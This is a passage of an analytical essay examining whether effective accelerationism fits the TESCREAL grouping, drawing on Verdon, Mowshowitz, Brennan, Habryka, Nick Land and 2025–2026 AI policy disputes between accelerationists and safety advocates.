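Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI from within the Rationalist community, went further in December 2023, just after *Forbes* had named Verdon, which he condemned. He argued that Verdon expects the actions he supports to kill everyone and thinks this would be a good result. Yudkowsky had similarly said that he and Verdon barely disagree about what would happen, but do disagree about whether it would be terrible. If they are right, Torres is wrong about the most important similarity, because Verdon and the doomers want different futures. Mowshowitz did not extend the charge to the whole movement, citing surveys in which only about 15% of people using the e/acc label took this position.

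Several readers disputed his account of Verdon in the comments. They pointed to passages in which e/acc's founders value consciousness, and one called the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about it plainly false. Another relayed a friend's opinion that utilitarian effective altruists have to accept much of what e/acc says about humans not being special. The friend thought the real difference was whether markets would make AI safe by default, and repeated an acquaintance's remark that the whole quarrel looked like transhumanist infighting. That remark is very close to Torres's view, but it comes from people who weren't trying to discredit either side.

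Verdon's later statements don't fully fit either account. He told Hsu in 2026 that he wanted a "symbiotic outcome" and hoped to avoid a war between people and machines, which is hard to reconcile with welcoming everyone's death. He also predicted that humans who stay as they are will gradually die out, and said he was at peace with every possible future, including one of machines with no connection to humans. He doesn't seem to want human extinction, but he doesn't treat human survival as necessary for success.

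Mowshowitz also called e/acc the "Waluigi" of EA, after Nintendo's villainous inversion of Luigi. An inversion is based on its original, so even this insult implies a relationship. Like Bensinger and Shear, he said that the people accelerationists call decels are mostly technology enthusiasts with libertarian leanings, and natural allies on almost everything else. Hsu, by contrast, tried to recall a doomer who was a strong free-market libertarian and couldn't think of one. Both men were only giving their impressions, so Torres's description of longtermists as libertarians still needs better evidence than a few posts.

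### A galaxy that feels nothing

In a hypothetical future, machines have filled a galaxy. They use $10^{36}$ watts, exactly 3 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, and keep repairing themselves and building more machines. None of them feels anything, and no conscious being is left anywhere.

For a longtermist who cares about the total amount of pleasurable experience, this galaxy is worth nothing. It is no better than a dead one, and much worse than the Earth today. (A longtermist who also valued knowledge or beauty for its own sake might give the galaxy some credit.)

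The energy argument leads to the opposite conclusion. The galaxy uses about $5 \times 10^{22}$ times as much power as humanity does now, so if more energy use is better, this future is among the best available. But it also contains no consciousness, and e/acc's founders consider the loss of consciousness the worst outcome of all.

In their 2022 text, the founders try to avoid the problem by predicting that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold. They say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence because it would lose out to the conscious kind. If so, energy use and consciousness would grow together and nobody would have to choose between them. But they give no evidence for this, and they don't say which they would choose if they were wrong. One of Mowshowitz's readers noted that the first AGI may well not be conscious, so someone who thinks that losing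 consciousness is the worst possible outcome has a reason not to hurry.

The agreement with longtermists therefore depends on which statement the founders would keep. In the passage Torres quotes, consciousness comes first. Verdon leaned the other way in a 2026 interview, telling Hsu that suffering is not an objective thing in physics, and that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of how likely a creature is to survive. He called a civilization's total intelligence, which he calculates by multiplying its power in watts by its intelligence per watt, "the ultimate good". The unfeeling galaxy could score very highly on that measure. Yet he also said that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and that whether machines are conscious was becoming a serious question. He still has no consistent ranking, and the parallel that helped Torres most is less secure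 than it looked in 2023.

### Has Verdon changed his mind about EA?

Verdon's tone has softened. At Manifest, surrounded by people he called doomers, he said that he had come to challenge their beliefs and have his own challenged, and that he hoped for a synthesis. He told effective altruists, "I know you mean well", and said he thought Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was a good person. He has also shifted slightly on government, saying that he used to want complete decentralization but now thinks some balance is necessary and that AI may eventually need some regulation, though he opposed every current proposal.

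His opinion of EA itself has changed much less. He had already told Fridman in 2023 that both sides were trying to do good. Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) summarized his view by saying that doomers are taking humanity "in the worst possible direction", and in 2026 he still called their pessimism a "mind virus". He still accuses effective altruists of pursuing pleasure at the expense of progress, and of building institutions that power-seekers will capture. His main new theme is "hyperstition", the idea that a belief can make itself come true. He argues that people who dwell on AI doom make it more likely.

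He said that Twitter's algorithm rewarded extremes, so his online character deliberately took the "antipodal point" to the prevailing opinion, whatever his own position between safety and unlimited acceleration. Much of the hostility of 2022 and 2023 was therefore tactical, and it is poor evidence of how far apart the two philosophies are.

When one of Hsu's colleagues asked whether the doomers had helped to bring about the AI boom, Verdon said that they had "sort of spawned the current market cycle". By his account, they described human-level AI so vividly that the heads of AI companies saw a valuable product in it, and then recruited believers to build it. Gebru and Torres make a similar claim about what drives the AGI race, but in Verdon's version the executives were using the ideology and may not have believed it.

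### Rejecting a relative and rejecting the bundle

Verdon could be right that e/acc is unlike EA and transhumanism even if Gebru and Torres are right about the seven ideologies they group together. He also groups effective altruists, Rationalists and doomers into one school of thought, which he says was the only ideology in the Bay Area's AI labs when he arrived. He complains of being outside that group and having to fight it.

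Mowshowitz's attack on Verdon also doesn't challenge the bundle. A Rationalist might find Verdon's values repellent and still agree that Rationalism, EA and longtermism developed together. Brennan, by contrast, criticizes the grouping itself, and that criticism would apply even if Verdon and the effective altruists claimed kinship. Accepting kinship doesn't require accepting the bundle either. Prisco gladly connects e/acc with the Extropians, but someone can take pride in that ancestry without agreeing that it goes back to eugenics.

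## Which objections to the grouping hold?

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Brennan criticizes the bundle but first grants that Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and Andreessen, who thinks delay kills people, argue from the same assumptions: human minds aren't special, the future will get very strange very quickly, AI is among the most important technologies, and intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would find Republicans and Democrats similar, because both think citizens should choose their leaders by voting and the same laws should apply to everyone. We call that common ground "liberal democracy", and Brennan thinks the term "TESCREALism" can help confused outsiders in the same way.

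Brennan objects to the next step, in which Torres treats people who hold one of these ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist can accept the arguments for worrying about AI and still reject transhumanism, which is a good reason not to infer people's beliefs from their associates. The objection weakens Torres's case about e/acc less, because that case rests mostly on what Verdon and his colleagues wrote.

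The analogy also supports Torres's case more than Brennan seems to intend, because liberal democracy is itself an ideology that both American parties share. One of the four assumptions, that our descendants *should* spread across the stars, is also a goal, and two parties that shared it would have more in common than a belief in elections.

Two years later, in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Brennan saw less common ground, saying that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates think it could kill everyone or build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy. If so, Andreessen doesn't expect rapid, radical change. But he has also written that AI could help with "curing all diseases" and "achieving interstellar travel", as Torres noted in Truthdig in June 2023. Either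 would go beyond what the internet has done. The contrast also doesn't apply to Verdon, who wants civilization to use the energy of whole galaxies. Brennan still accepted some kinship between the camps, comparing them to Lutherans, who in Brennan's words hate "a different kind of Lutheran" the most.

Brennan's objection about death is stronger. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the AGI race would be one in which our species is "marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". Brennan answered that Yudkowsky is one of the most anti-death people they have ever met. Torres is entitled to think an upload with Brennan's memories and personality would not be Brennan, they said, but not to sneer at people who disagree. If an upload is the same person, then a transhumanist who wants to be uploaded is trying to survive. Verdon would upload himself too, but he is "for death"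 and doesn't need any copy of himself to last. A phrase like "posthuman future" covers two different attitudes, the hope of living forever and the willingness to be replaced.

Torres's own position may make the camps look closer than they are. Brennan quotes an earlier piece in which Torres proposed "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". To someone that far from both camps, almost any two technology enthusiasts will seem close. Torres can still be right about what e/acc and EA share, but the gap between them looks small partly because Torres is so far from both.

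### Has anyone met a cosmist?

In a June 2023 essay titled "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh argued that the acronym was a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumped together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. They criticized the acronym again in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives to it.

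Hughes is something of a counterexample, since he is a left-wing transhumanist. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are another, as they describe a socialist society, run by mostly benevolent machines, whose citizens routinely redesign their own bodies. Libertarian Extropians and socialist transhumanists want incompatible societies.

Contradictions among the ideologies don't rule out grouping them, because Gebru and Torres describe overlapping movements rather than a single creed. Historians call both anarchists and Leninists socialists despite their contradictory views, and Torres can point to people like Bostrom who belonged to several of the movements. Hughes does show that transhumanists don't necessarily favor free markets. E/acc's support for free markets, which the Extropians shared, is therefore evidence of a link with the Extropians, or with libertarians in general, but not with the other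 six ideologies.

Torres has accepted a similar point about history. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+*, told Torres in an interview for Mindplex that between 2007 and 2010 he mostly heard about longer lives and other enhancements. The idea of sacrificing nearly everybody now alive for imaginary future people "did not seem to be much in circulation". Torres said that sounded right, and connected the idea to humanity's "potential", which is central to longtermism. So at least one of the bundle's most alarming ideas was not part of ordinary transhumanism, although Bostrom had already written about potential in 2002.

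In the best-known joke about the acronym, Oliver Habryka, who revived LessWrong in 2017, said, "I've never in my life met a Cosmist," and added that he was apparently in cahoots with them to steer the development of AI. He was speaking in *The Deep Lore of LightHaven with Oliver Habryka*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy. Cosmists do exist. Goertzel wrote their manifesto, and Prisco is one. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of Extropianism, so Habryka may well know people who hold cosmist views but don't use the name. But he has spent ten years in the field without meeting anyone who does use it, which suggests that cosmism was never much of a movement in his part of the Bay Area.

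The joke is awkward for the list of seven ideologies, but it doesn't count against including e/acc, because Verdon is one of the few people who say they have borrowed from cosmism.

Habryka said that there was "a meaningful thing here" and that he understood why people wanted a word for it. His own phrase was roughly "the extended rationalist, effective altruism, AI safety and existential risk ecosystem", which he admitted was a mouthful. He objected that people had invented "TESCREAL" to attack the group, so adopting it would be like accepting a name from someone who called you baby killers. His list covers roughly the last three ideologies in the acronym and leaves out accelerationists. E/acc would fit more easily under "Grey Tribe", an existing term he also likes, which describes a much wider circle that includes the investor Paul Graham and parts of Silicon Valley.

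### Is the label too polemical?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account "is highly polemical" and ignores many strands in the history of AI that don't fit it. He said that if few scholars had engaged with it seriously, this was because Gebru and Torres used social media to attack anyone who disagreed. Torres replied that the term is relatively new, that people use it with "growing frequency", and that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". Torres added that the movement is dangerous and often racist, which is good reason to be a bit upset about it.

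Torres is right that an angry description can be accurate. The charge of missing history is more serious, and Torres's reply doesn't address it. In the June 2023 Truthdig article, Torres acknowledged that Microsoft and Google also wanted profit, but still claimed that little of what was happening in AI made sense outside the TESCREAL framework. That claim is too strong, because a machine that could do most office work would have interested investors even if they had never read Bostrom. The charge matters less for e/acc, though, because a movement can belong to a family of ideas even if those ideas didn't cause the AI race.

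Frequent use also doesn't prove serious engagement. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper by Silva and Serena Oduro, relies on Gebru and Torres to connect the AI safety movement with eugenics, and concludes that the field's neglect of anti-Black racism is no accident. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the papers to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central.

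The growth of safety research is a useful finding, but the figures on race are partly a product of the method. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one category and defined "ethics" to include discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would usually count as ethics even if it also had a lot to do with safety. Even a perfect count would not show why safety researchers write so little about race. They might have inherited eugenic attitudes, or they might just be writing about how to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. Silva and Oduro take their account of the bundle's ancestry from Gebru and Torres and do not test it with their data. They also apply it to the cautious side of the dispute, so their findings don't show whether e/acc belongs in the bundle too.

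### Who counts as a TESCREAList?

We can compare the competing definitions of a "TESCREAList" by applying them to Verdon and to an imaginary effective altruist. She gives a tenth of her income to buy malaria nets, because the evidence shows that they save lives cheaply, and has no interest in AGI or the far future.

| A TESCREAList is someone who ... | Verdon | The donor |
|---|---|---|
| endorses most or all of the seven ideologies | Only if variants of transhumanism count separately | No |
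| has a link to more than one | Yes | No, unless indirect links count |
| seems to endorse any of them | Yes | Yes |
| shares the techno-utopian vision | Yes | No |

Verdon can pass the strict test, which requires holding most of the bundle's seven ideologies, if transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism count as four. But Torres regards the last three as variations of transhumanism. If we count all four as one, the list shrinks to transhumanism, Rationalism, EA and longtermism, and "most" means three. Verdon then holds only one of these, or two if his concern for the far future makes him a longtermist, so he fails the test.

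Whether the donor counts as a TESCREAList depends on what "linked" means. She endorses only one of the ideologies. Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, has paid for both global health and longtermist work, and if taking its advice links her to longtermism, she becomes a TESCREAList because of somebody else's grants. But in a 2024 FAQ, Torres wrote that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, and not about AGI or longtermism, would not count as TESCREALists.

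That leaves the shared vision as the most sensible test. It gives the answers Torres wants in both cases. Oddly, though, this means including Verdon, who named his movement to mock effective altruists, and excluding a practicing effective altruist, even though EA supplies two of the acronym's eight letters. The test would also include a socialist reader of Banks who would like to live in the Culture. Anyone who adopts it has to ask what future a person hopes for, and can't decide by counting the ideologies that person holds.

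Loose boundaries alone are a weak objection. Nobody can say exactly who is a conservative, and the word is still useful. A critic goes wrong by using a broad definition to show how many powerful people belong, and then a strict description of the movement to show how dangerous they are. Torres put Bankman-Fried, Altman and Musk on the list under the "more than one" rule, but meeting that rule doesn't show that they accept the most extreme ideas in the bundle. Similarly, showing that e/acc's Verdon shares the vision doesn't make him answerable for Bostrom's views on population, or make Bostrom answerable for Verdon's views.

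### Nick Land's share

E/acc has an ancestor outside the seven ideologies. Torres mentions Nick Land only briefly in the December 2023 Truthdig article, as a far-right racist whose accelerationism has "some connection" with e/acc. The connection is closer than that suggests. Land's 1994 essay "Meltdown" opens with Earth "captured by a technocapital singularity", which is the phrase e/acc's founders use for their own goal. Torres treats that phrase as a sign of singularitarianism, but the founders could have got all of it from Land or his readers. (Land didn't invent the idea of a singularity, so there may be a common source further back.)

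E/acc also shares Land's view of history, in which technology and capital form a single process that feeds on itself, and people serve as its material more than they direct it. This view helps explain the parts of e/acc that fit longtermism worst. An early e/acc website, which Religion News Service quotes, declared that the movement had "no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure" and promised "to preserve the light of technocapital". In the passages that Torres uses to compare the camps, Verdon instead speaks of the light of *consciousness*, a phrase that a longtermist could have written, unlike "the light of technocapital".

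Land expected acceleration to dissolve humanity and offered no consolation, while e/acc's founders promise growth and human flourishing. So e/acc got some of its vocabulary and perhaps its view of capitalism from Land, but not its optimism or its physics.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, trace e/acc to this older accelerationism, which held that the way out of capitalism's problems was to push its dynamics further. They are economists who want rich countries to stop pursuing growth, and e/acc's faith in technology worries them less than its "blind faith in markets". They think its supporters want to manage twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. They also take seriously the possibility of AI causing human extinction. They would group e/acc with free-market capitalism and would count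 Yudkowsky's fears in favor of their own program.

E/acc's roots outside the TESCREAL ideologies don't refute Torres's claim that it belongs in the bundle. EA drew on moral philosophers who had no interest in transhumanism, and Gebru and Torres include it anyway. If ideologies are grouped by a shared vision, it doesn't matter where Verdon found his. But Land's influence does count against the stronger claim that the TESCREAL ideologies shaped e/acc "in many ways", because some of the evidence for that claim, including e/acc's talk of a singularity, could equally be explained by Land's influence.

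Many of e/acc's supporters may have joined for reasons unrelated to either lineage. The New Atlantis notes that the movement suddenly became popular among technologists who didn't work on AI, and explains this as a reaction to public distrust of the whole tech industry. Someone who put "e/acc" in their profile because they were tired of being told that technology is bad did not thereby endorse colonizing the galaxy.

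### What the camps did in 2025 and 2026

Torres wrote in Truthdig that the two camps' visions are "in practice, virtually indistinguishable". In context, Torres is comparing the futures the camps want, not their politics. Still, the phrase "in practice" makes the camps' actions since then relevant.

Effective accelerationists and AI safety advocates have mostly opposed each other on policy. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Andreessen's venture capital firm supported the ban, Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the *New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop it. That September, Anthropic endorsed a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans. Andreessen's firm also helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favor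 strict AI rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

Andreessen has called himself e/acc, but Anthropic is harder to label. Torres told Religion News Service that "it's essentially an EA company", and many of its founders and early backers had ties to EA, but its president, Daniela Amodei, has said she doesn't identify with the term. Anthropic's conduct is evidence about only one company with those ties, and a company may have commercial reasons for wanting rules that its rivals must also follow.

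Relations got worse in April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. The suspect had a history of mental illness, according to his family and lawyer, and had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky denounced the attack, said that "only law can prevent extinction", and partly blamed accelerationists. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult".

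The objection therefore holds against anyone who treats the camps as political allies. Torres replies that the camps can look alike to people who are worried about something else. Silva and Oduro point out that the safety frameworks AI companies publish concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most, with the exception of Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no trigger for racial discrimination. A law built around such frameworks would do little for a Black applicant whom an algorithm wrongly turns down for a loan, and having no law would do nothing for her. This shows that both camps neglect a problem, but which of them wins could still matter to her, because the law could protect her from other dangers.

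People divide differently again over whether to pause AI development. Yudkowsky wants to shut the work down. Anthropic asks for rules but builds some of the most powerful models in the world, and Verdon wants everyone to build faster. Brennan, who has friends at Anthropic, describes parties at which half the guests think the other half are "driving humanity extinct". Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On this question Torres is closer to Yudkowsky than Anthropic is, although Torres puts Yudkowsky in the bundle and rejects his vision of the future.
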